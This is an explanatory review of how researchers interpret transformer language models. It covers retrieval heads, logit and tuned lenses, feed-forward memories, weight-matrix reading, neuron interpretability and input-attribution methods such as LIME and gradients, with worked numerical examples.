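When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads did far less damage. When only a few retrieval heads were off, models typically recovered part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. When more were off, the models produced fluent sentences with invented content.

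Bayram got an even cleaner result with needles containing random five-character codes, which no model could have memorized. Switching off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, while switching off 87 random heads did not change it.

Removing the heads also does fairly specific damage. Wu and colleagues found that a Mistral model became less accurate on questions about recent news articles and on problems it solved by writing out its reasoning, which requires it to keep referring back to the text. Removing the heads made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

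These experiments are the best evidence that attention patterns can lead researchers to parts of a model that matter, but they don't show that there is one correct list of those parts. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) dropped the copying requirement and chose heads in which the words of a question give the most weight to the relevant passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by Wu's score. Switching off their 32 heads nearly wiped out performance on the needle test, while switching off Wu's 32 hurt it much less. Bayram compared two ways of detecting retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 and found that only 22% of the heads picked by at least one method were picked by both.

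The attention weights in well-chosen heads help locate relevant text. Zhang and colleagues used them to rank passages by how much attention each received from the question. On a test of long chat histories, the top ten passages contained 91.8% of the relevant ones. Averaging over all heads gave 85.3%, and the better of two purpose-built neural retrievers gave 79.2%.

But location is only half of what a head does, since its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the running total. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied questions whose answer shares no words with the relevant phrase. The model might have to get from "Eiffel Tower" to "Yuki", the person whom the text places near it. Their score for one head and one position is

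φ = u · (α W v)

where α is the attention weight, v the value vector, W the head's output matrix and u the direction that raises the score of the correct answer. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Another gives it only 0.08 and has a φ of 1.3. A reader of attention weights would pick the wrong head.

In Qwen3-8B, switching off the 50 heads with the highest scores on this measure lowered answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching off 50 of Wu's heads lowered it to 0.292. The model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic. Gema and colleagues also tested whether removing any heads that push strongly toward the answer would cause the same drop. They removed heads that pushed just as hard but drew on text outside the relevant phrase, and quality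 stayed near its starting level.

Their results support attention more than the illustration suggests. They also ranked heads by attention alone, comparing the weight on the relevant phrase with the weight elsewhere. This ranking did about as well on two of six models and better on one, though it was less reliable overall. Attention seems to be a decent guide to which heads matter, as long as someone then tests them.

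The results are similar for models that handle both images and text. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave such models ten images and a question about one of them. A single head's attention weights identified the right image 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the best of three dedicated retrieval models. They then trained a small retriever on each head's output to test whether the output also identified the image. Only 35 to 47 heads ranked in the top 100 by both attention and output, and removing these heads had the most consistent effect on the models' answers.

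### A head's usual job and one particular answer

This evidence supports the claim that some heads have a usual function. It gives much less support to the claim that attention weights explain why a model produced a particular output. Clark and colleagues say they want to understand what a model has learned, and that a head that tracks a grammatical relation is worth knowing about even if the model doesn't always use it for its predictions.

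Head 8-10's 86.8% accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show that the head found the right verb in a particular review or affected that review's label. Jain and Wallace object that quite different weights can give the same answer, but their objection concerns explanations of single outputs and doesn't refute the findings about what heads usually do.

Retrieval heads come closer to explaining single outputs, because a researcher can observe them while the model is failing. Wu and colleagues did this with no heads switched off. When a model extracted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the document. When it made something up, they mostly attended to the first token, which carries little information. A researcher can therefore explain a particular invented answer by showing that the retrieval heads never attended to the relevant passage, and the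 switching-off experiments make that explanation credible.

Even then, a list of heads that retrieve on average can miss the ones at work in a given case. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked which heads were copying at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B about 13 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some point, and the active set changed considerably from one token to the next. (That is compatible with stable scores across documents, since an average can stay the same while its parts vary.)

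Lin and colleagues then tested the active heads. At each step they had the model generate a token, noted which heads had copied it, discarded the token, switched those heads off and had the model generate again. This did more damage than switching off the same number of heads from the top of the average ranking. Other heads, including several of the usual retrieval heads, did some of the copying instead, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% by the time 20 active heads were off. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this method uses the token the model has just produced to select heads. That is fine for explaining an output that already exists.

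The procedure relies on the model copying its answer from the input, so that a researcher can compare the token with the largest weight to the token in the answer. When a model classifies a review, a label such as "negative" usually doesn't appear in the text, so the researcher can't make this comparison. A heat map that highlights "waste" doesn't explain how the model got from that word to the label.

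## The case for reading hidden states and weight matrices

Researchers can translate hidden states and weight matrices into words, which makes the step from a highlighted word to an answer easier to follow than it is in attention weights. They do this with the model's output matrix, which holds one vector for each token. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with the last hidden state. Earlier hidden states have the same length as the last one, as do many of the vectors in the weight matrices, and researchers can therefore use them to score tokens in the same way.

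Supporters of these methods like that they add little or nothing to the model. A probe can only look for properties its trainer chose beforehand, and the newer decoders that describe hidden states in sentences are themselves trained models. The output matrix, by contrast, is already part of the model. Whether it gives sensible results in the middle of the network depends on the model and layer, and has to be tested.

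### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the simplest of these methods, the logit lens, in 2020. (A logit is a raw score before softmax.) It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state at one position after a middle layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.
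3. Multiply the result by the output matrix to get a score for every token, and apply softmax to get probabilities.
4. Read the tokens at the top of the list.

Suppose hidden states have only four entries and the vocabulary only three words (the numbers are invented). After a middle layer, the state at the end of "Data visualization empowers" is (5, 5, 1, 1). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so normalization gives (1, 1, −1, −1). The remaining layers add (−4, 0, 0, 4), so the last state is (1, 5, 1, 5), which normalizes to (−1, 1, −1, 1).

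| Word | Its vector in the output matrix | Score at the middle layer | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| them | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| users | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logit lens therefore gives "people" at the middle layer, and the model outputs "users".

The reading at the middle layer is exactly what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. For a particular output, researchers can use such readings to find the layer where the answer became the top prediction and look there for the cause. But the readings don't identify the cause or show that the later layers used "people".

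In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) took similar readings from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For roughly a third of its predictions, the word the model finally predicted already ranked first in the bottom few layers, and that share rose quickly from layer 10.

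### Why the logit lens fails, and the tuned lens

The logit lens works less well on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word in more than half of the layers was often the input word at that position.

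Readings that look sensible can still favor certain words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each word's probability over many texts, once under the lens and once in the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a word gets a high score at layer 10 on nearly every text, a high score on one text is poor evidence of how the model processed that text.

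Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. The later layers may add roughly the same vector every time, so the network can come to rely on that vector, which the logit lens leaves out. Different layers may also represent the same information along different directions, so the output matrix decodes the earlier layers incorrectly.

The tuned lens corrects for both before it applies the logit lens:

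TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Each layer gets its own matrix A and vector b. The vector represents the average of what the later layers add, and the matrix changes coordinates. For example, if a layer stored information in its fourth entry that the output matrix uses from the first, A could move it to the first.

This requires some training, although the model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues adjust A and b until the reading matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's output rather than the word that actually came next in the text, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks. A full set takes under an hour to train on one machine with eight graphics processors. A set trained on a base model also works well on fine-tuned versions of it. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit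 lens and predicted text better in every model family they tried.

Tuned-lens readings mean something slightly different, however. A reading at layer 5 is the best prediction of the model's final output that a linear correction can make from the hidden state at that layer. The prediction could in principle rely on information there that the model itself doesn't use.

To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, erased them one at a time from the running model's hidden states, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In another test, on a smaller model, they replaced part of the hidden state with the same part from another text.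 The lens's output and the model's output shifted in more similar ways at late layers than at early ones, so readings from early layers are less trustworthy.

When a model gives a wrong answer, a lens can show whether earlier layers favored the correct one, which the output alone can't show. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contains worked examples with incorrect labels. In three models, the lens was most accurate at a fairly early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the last layer.

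The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer method that measures the later layers' effect instead of ignoring it or training a correction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in one vector changes each number in another. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions and uses the average to translate a middle layer into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their revised version groups similar hidden states, fits a separate table to each group and in practice mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It picks out intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they call this work preliminary.

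### Feed-forward layers as memories

A lens shows that "users" overtook "people" at some layer, but not which part of the layer was responsible. Much of the work on that question concerns the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva and colleagues write a feed-forward block (leaving out some constants) as

FF(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the block's input, each kᵢ is a row of the first weight matrix and each vᵢ is a row of the second. The function f sets negative numbers to zero. They call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value because the block works much like attention: it compares x with each key, and the resulting coefficient mᵢ determines how much of the matching value it adds. Unlike in attention, these keys and values are fixed parameters, and the coefficients don't have to sum to 1.

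To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys, 10 from each of the 16 layers. For each sampled key, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the stretches of text fitted a pattern. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. In general, keys in layers 1 to 9 matched surface features such as a shared last word, while those in layers 10 to 16 more often matched topics.

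This is a good result, but the patterns describe only what a key responds to most strongly, because the 25 stretches are the most extreme cases from a corpus of over 100 million tokens. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, many of them presumably much more weakly.

The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues scored each one against the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the word that came next in its key's best example. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance. Some pairs fit very well. For one value in layer 15, the top word was "part", which came next in 92% of its key's 50 best examples.

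In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) no longer required a value to predict one exact word. They gave annotators the top 30 tokens for each value and asked for any theme that covered at least four. One value in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. The study also added a control, in which annotators judged random vectors with the same statistics as the values.

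| Vectors | Top tokens that fit a theme, Wikipedia model | Top tokens that fit a theme, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

People evidently find themes in random lists fairly often, which accounts for a good part of the raw figures. But the gap is large in both models. Geva and colleagues also think annotators missed some real themes, because the lists come without context and include word fragments and rare words.

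The same study shows how to divide up the credit for one output. When a block adds mᵢvᵢ to the hidden state, it multiplies the probability of a word w, before rescaling, by

exp(mᵢ × (e_w · vᵢ))

where e_w is the word's vector in the output matrix. The dot product e_w · vᵢ is the same for every text, while mᵢ depends on the input. If the dot product is 2 and the coefficient is 0.5, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. A researcher can list the values with the largest contributions on a given text and see which words each one raised.

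In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues examined the points where the word the model eventually output became the top candidate and stayed there. The ten largest contributions in the layer gave that word an average score of 1.3. For words that were losing the top position, the average was 0.1. So a word usually loses the top position because others overtake it, not because the layer lowers its score.

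These readings also predict the effects of changing the model. Increasing the coefficients of ten value vectors in GPT-2, chosen for the words they promote, reduced the toxicity of its text by almost 50%.

A single memory rarely explains a whole prediction, though. In the 2020 study, a layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its values at least 68% of the time. When one value did agree, the word was usually a very common one, such as "the" or "of". The formula also covers only a value's direct effect on the output, not any effect it has by changing what later layers compute.

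### Reading attention heads without any text

Attention heads have weight matrices too, and Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 how to read them by multiplying them together in pairs. The query and key matrices only ever act jointly, as do the value matrix and the matrix that writes the head's output back into the running total. Each head therefore comes down to two products:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ
W_VO = W_V W_O

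An attention head's query-key matrix determines how strongly one hidden state attends to another, and its output-value matrix determines what the head adds as a result. A researcher can study both matrices without running the model.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, expressed both products in terms of vocabulary items. Elhage and colleagues had worked with simplified models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, but Dar and colleagues applied the idea to all the weight matrices of GPT-2 medium. If E is the matrix of word vectors, EᵀW_QK E has an entry for every pair of vocabulary items, which measures how strongly one attends to the other. Each entry of EᵀW_VO E measures how much attending to one item raises the score of another. GPT-2 has about 50,000 items, so each matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, and people read only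 the largest ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "Paris" is (1, 0), the vector for "France" is (0, 1), and a head's W_VO turns (1, 0) into (0, 2). Attending to "Paris" then pushes the output toward "France". With an attention weight of 0.5, the head adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the score of "France". A heat map of the attention weights would show the 0.5, but not the 2 or the push toward "France".

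The translation is approximate. It ignores normalization and constant terms. The algebra requires an exact inverse of E, but Dar and colleagues use the transpose because the top entries it produces represent the original vector better. The translation also assumes that a model turns hidden states into scores with a single matrix, which is true of GPT-2 but not of BERT.

Dar and colleagues nevertheless got useful results. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 on movie reviews, the changes in its parameters translated into words that express opinions about movies. They also compared the weights of two BERT models in vocabulary space. The models had started training from different random numbers, but each layer of one closely matched the corresponding layer of the other, despite BERT's more complicated output step. Finally, they used vocabulary space to transfer a fine-tuned review classifier into a model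 that had never learned the task. Most attempts failed, but about 30% gave a classifier with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Vocabulary space clearly captures some of what the weights do.

Reading weight matrices has the major advantage of not depending on test inputs. Someone who studies attention weights can miss a behavior that none of the test sentences triggered, while the weight matrices contain it either way. However, a matrix doesn't explain any particular output. It gives a tendency, such as "France" attending to "Paris", and whether that tendency appears in a given text depends on which other words are present and how much the hidden states have mixed by that layer. To explain one output, a researcher has to run the text and put the real hidden states back into the formula.

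### Whether single neurons are readable

Most researchers call a key and its value together a neuron. On each input, a neuron has one activation, the coefficient mᵢ, and adds its fixed output vector, multiplied by mᵢ, to the hidden state. In many current models the activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of the vector.

For several years, most researchers doubted that single neurons were worth reading. One neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and the front ends of cars, and many others seemed to have similarly unrelated triggers, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, researchers first have to separate the concepts using a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. Fereidouni,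 Haider and colleagues (2026) still call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models.

Two studies from 2023 suggested that few neurons can be interpreted. Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI used an automated method and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

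Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed sides in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles.

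On this account, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated functions do so because their original function expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final state might call its triggers unrelated. Measuring tools can also give that false impression. An automated tool listed unrelated functions for a neuron for the Titanic, but it analyzed only the preceding text and missed that the word "boat" often came next.

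Cammarata also reexamined InceptionV1, an image model that had supplied much of the evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. This is stronger evidence than the audit of Qwen3-32B because the experiment changed only the architecture and observed the result, but it concerns an image model. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

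Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire have tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. Another model, given only a description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text is usually about something else. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activations with ones guessed from the description. In the high range, where descriptions work best, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

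Strong activations also contribute most to the model's predictions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers the worry about reading only a neuron's top examples, since weaker activations seem to matter less. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

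Anthropic published a different kind of evidence that November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the hidden state, using the J-lens to translate the output vectors into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", which is correct both times because the program is called John the Ripper.

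In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron that added one concept on one text and an unrelated concept on another would pass Shone and Dunlap's test, because it never adds both at once. That is arguably the right test for explaining a single output, since only the concept added for that output matters.

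Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This conflicts slightly with the reasoning behind the tuned lens, which exists partly because layers seem to represent things differently. Both could be true if the hidden state's overall makeup changes with depth while a given vector still pushes toward the same words. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that adding neurons' output vectors to the hidden state steers a model about as well as trained methods do, which also suggests that the vectors mean roughly what they appear to.

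The number of neurons involved may be the harder problem for explaining a particular output. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

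According to the same study, the low share in Goodfire's model excludes one always-active block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Counting that block raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. The study doesn't test the 90% claim, and each of the 286,000 neurons could have a clear function. But to learn why the largest Gemma 3 model chose one word, a researcher would still have to find the few descriptions that matter among hundreds of thousands.

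## The case for explaining a model from outside

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer usually wants to know which parts of the input mattered. The function of a head or a neuron doesn't tell them this, because later layers may not use its output or may reverse its effect. A method that works from outside tests the whole path from input to output. Nobody has to choose a layer or a head, and some versions work without access to the model's internals. The result is an input attribution, a score for each part of the input.

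### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original answer falls:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A dull and tedious film" a probability of 0.96 of being negative (the numbers are invented).

| Word removed | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.00 |
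| dull | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| and | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| tedious | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

This takes six runs, one for the full sentence and one with each word removed. The method ranks the right words first, but their scores are oddly small. Either word alone is nearly enough to make the review negative, so removing just one changes little. If removing both lowers the probability to 0.40, the pair accounts for a drop of 0.56, which leave-one-out can't measure. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran into this problem in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where a procedure that removed one feature at a time explained decision trees poorly because a single removal often had no effect.

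### LIME

Their own method, LIME, removes words in random combinations. It takes four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the original answer.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present, using only a few words. Its coefficients are the scores.

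The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's probability for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is the weight.

In the example, the probability is 0.96 with both adjectives, 0.90 with only "dull", 0.92 with only "tedious" and 0.40 with neither. If these four copies count equally, the coefficient for "dull" is the average of its effect with "tedious" present (0.04) and absent (0.50), which is 0.27. The same calculation gives 0.29 for "tedious". These scores are much closer to what a reader would expect.

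Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any input, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

LIME also revealed a serious flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). The classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model with no attention weights to read.

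Another experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on photos in which wolves always had snow behind them and huskies never did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that such explanations help people, though the planted flaw was extremely easy to see.

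### Gradient scores

Anyone who has the model's weights can get scores with less computation. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change to each number in each word vector. A common score, gradient × input, is the dot product of a word's gradient with its vector.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity, which the gradient measures, from saliency, which is what the word contributed to the output. If the gradient at some position is (3, 0) and the word's vector is (0, 1), the output is very sensitive to changes in the first coordinate. But the word's vector is 0 in that coordinate, so the dot product of the gradient and the vector, which measures saliency, is 0.

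Gradients can also miss an important input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

At x = 1 the output is about 0.993, and setting x to 0 reduces it to 0. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the gradient there is only 0.034. Integrated gradients, which takes more computation, averages the gradient at many steps between a baseline (here 0) and the real input, then multiplies by the distance between them. This gives the full 0.993, but the analyst has to choose the baseline, and a different one can change the scores considerably.

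*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the same complaint more generally. People want to know what would happen if a word were removed. That is a large change, and a gradient reliably predicts its effect only if the model is roughly linear over that range. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and a user may have no way to check.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backward and divides it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared it with plain gradients on 60 language model failures. Altering the tokens that relevance propagation ranked highest fixed every failure, typically after about two tokens, while altering those that gradients ranked highest left some unfixed.

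### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers who offer attention as an explanation usually want to show which input words were most relevant to a prediction. The intended user is usually a model developer, who needs the explanation to be faithful and doesn't much care whether it looks plausible. They find no good argument for using attention for that goal and that user.

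The main argument for explaining a model from outside is that input attribution typically covers the whole computation, from word vectors to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. By that step, the hidden states have mixed information from many words.

They also reject the argument that attention is more convenient, since computing a gradient takes only one more line of code and one backward pass. Researchers sometimes evaluate attention by how well it correlates with gradient scores, which raises the question of why they don't use those scores directly.

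Even in translation, where the case for attention is strongest, the evidence for it is weaker than the heat maps suggest. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which input attribution produced better word alignments than attention did.

Bastings and Filippova have no quarrel with research into what attention heads do, which they consider a perfectly good question.

They also admit that a list of scores explains a prediction only in a narrow sense. A reader can't tell from the scores for "dull" and "tedious", for example, that either word alone would have been enough to produce the prediction.

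### Closed models and generated text

Companies often sell access to a model without releasing its weights. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that such access exposes neither attention weights nor gradients. Methods like leave-one-out and LIME therefore have an advantage over gradient scores on closed models.

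Even those methods are harder to use when the output is a paragraph instead of a label, because each altered prompt produces a new text, which costs money and is hard to compare with the old one. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, keep the closed model's answer fixed and use a smaller open model to compute how probable that answer is under altered prompts. They report more informative scores than leave-one-out, with far fewer calls to the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues train a substitute on the closed model's prompts and responses, then use it to train a second network that picks out the influential sentences. Both approaches lose some of the directness that makes explaining a model from outside attractive, since a sentence that matters to the substitute may not matter to the original.

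Generated text also makes it ambiguous what it means to ask which inputs mattered. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it produces "noir", its input includes the French words it has already written, which help predict the next one. To find where the meaning came from, a user should hold those words fixed and score only the prompt, which points to "black". On 120 questions put to a small open model, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. A user could easily and wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered.

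### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing "dull" from the example leaves "A and tedious film", which few reviewers would write, so the change in probability may partly reflect how the classifier handles broken sentences.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an analyst scores each word by comparing the classifier's output for that word with its output for a mask token. The mask token never appeared in the training examples, so the output for it depends largely on accidents such as the classifier's random initial weights, and so do the scores.

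Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word really did change this model's output, but they object that people take the score to reflect what the model learned from data. They propose adding copies of the training inputs with most of the words removed, so that the model is also trained on inputs like these. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The change seems minor for developers, but an auditor with a finished model can't make it.

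In their experiments on two transformers, with equal computing budgets, neither of the established methods, LIME and integrated gradients, consistently beat a random search for the words that most affected the prediction. Only the researchers' own search method did. LIME's 90% success rate came from much simpler classifiers.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods: LIME, the related KernelSHAP, and four based on gradients. For a recurrent network that sorted news by topic, they took the top 11 words from each method. Most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time. Some pairs agreed more on a less strict test that ignored rank. Plain gradients and gradient × input, for example, shared 61% of their top words.

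The correlation between rankings depended heavily on the unit of explanation. It was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of images, and 0.001 for two gradient methods that scored individual pixels.

Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they had often encountered disagreements between explanation methods. In a separate study of how practitioners resolve these disagreements, 86% of responses came from practitioners who described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they had no answer.

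Sarpong and Commey reply that methods often disagree because they measure different things. Leave-one-out gives "dull" a score of 0.04 and LIME gives it 0.27. Both scores are correct, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing "dull" from the full sentence, while LIME averages over sentences with and without "tedious". Such a disagreement isn't evidence that either method misdescribes the model, but it does mean that "Which words mattered?" is too vague to settle which method to use, and users rarely know which more precise question they need answered.

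*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) links some disagreement between explanations to methods that systematically favor certain words or positions, and argues that these biases can depend on the method, the type of model and even the random seed.

### One behavior, several explanations

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes models trained to be explained, calls it a deeper problem that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. For example, one model might reject a loan application because of the applicant's income, while another might reject it because of their savings. Both explanations could be entirely faithful, and the one the applicant hears depends on which of the two models training happened to produce.

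Models that work differently ought to have different explanations, so this is not really an argument that attributions are wrong. It applies equally to attention weights and hidden states. It matters most when someone acts on the explanation. For example, an applicant may spend a year building up savings, then find that the bank has retrained its model and now looks at income.

Conversely, a single explanation can fit many models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs. For tabular data, they prove that a gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because functions with the same value and slope at one point can differ almost arbitrarily elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows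 that the model's slopes and curvature are small. So an attribution may correctly describe one decision but give an applicant no guarantee about the next one, unless someone also vouches for the model's smoothness.

### The effect of training the last layer

*How to Probe* tested the common assumption that post-hoc methods work the same way however a model was trained. The experiments froze image models and trained only a new final classification layer, once with cross-entropy, the usual loss, and once with binary cross-entropy, which judges each class separately.

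The researchers scored the explanations by showing the classifier a grid of images from different classes and measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image from that class. With relevance propagation on one network, the score rose from 52% to 92% when they switched to binary cross-entropy. Scores for LIME and integrated gradients also rose. In the vision transformers they tested, the switch changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

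The likely cause is that cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Raw scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 5 and 4. Adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change the training loss, but a method that divides up a raw score divides up that constant too. The researchers built two final layers that gave identical predictions for every image, yet relevance propagation scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other.

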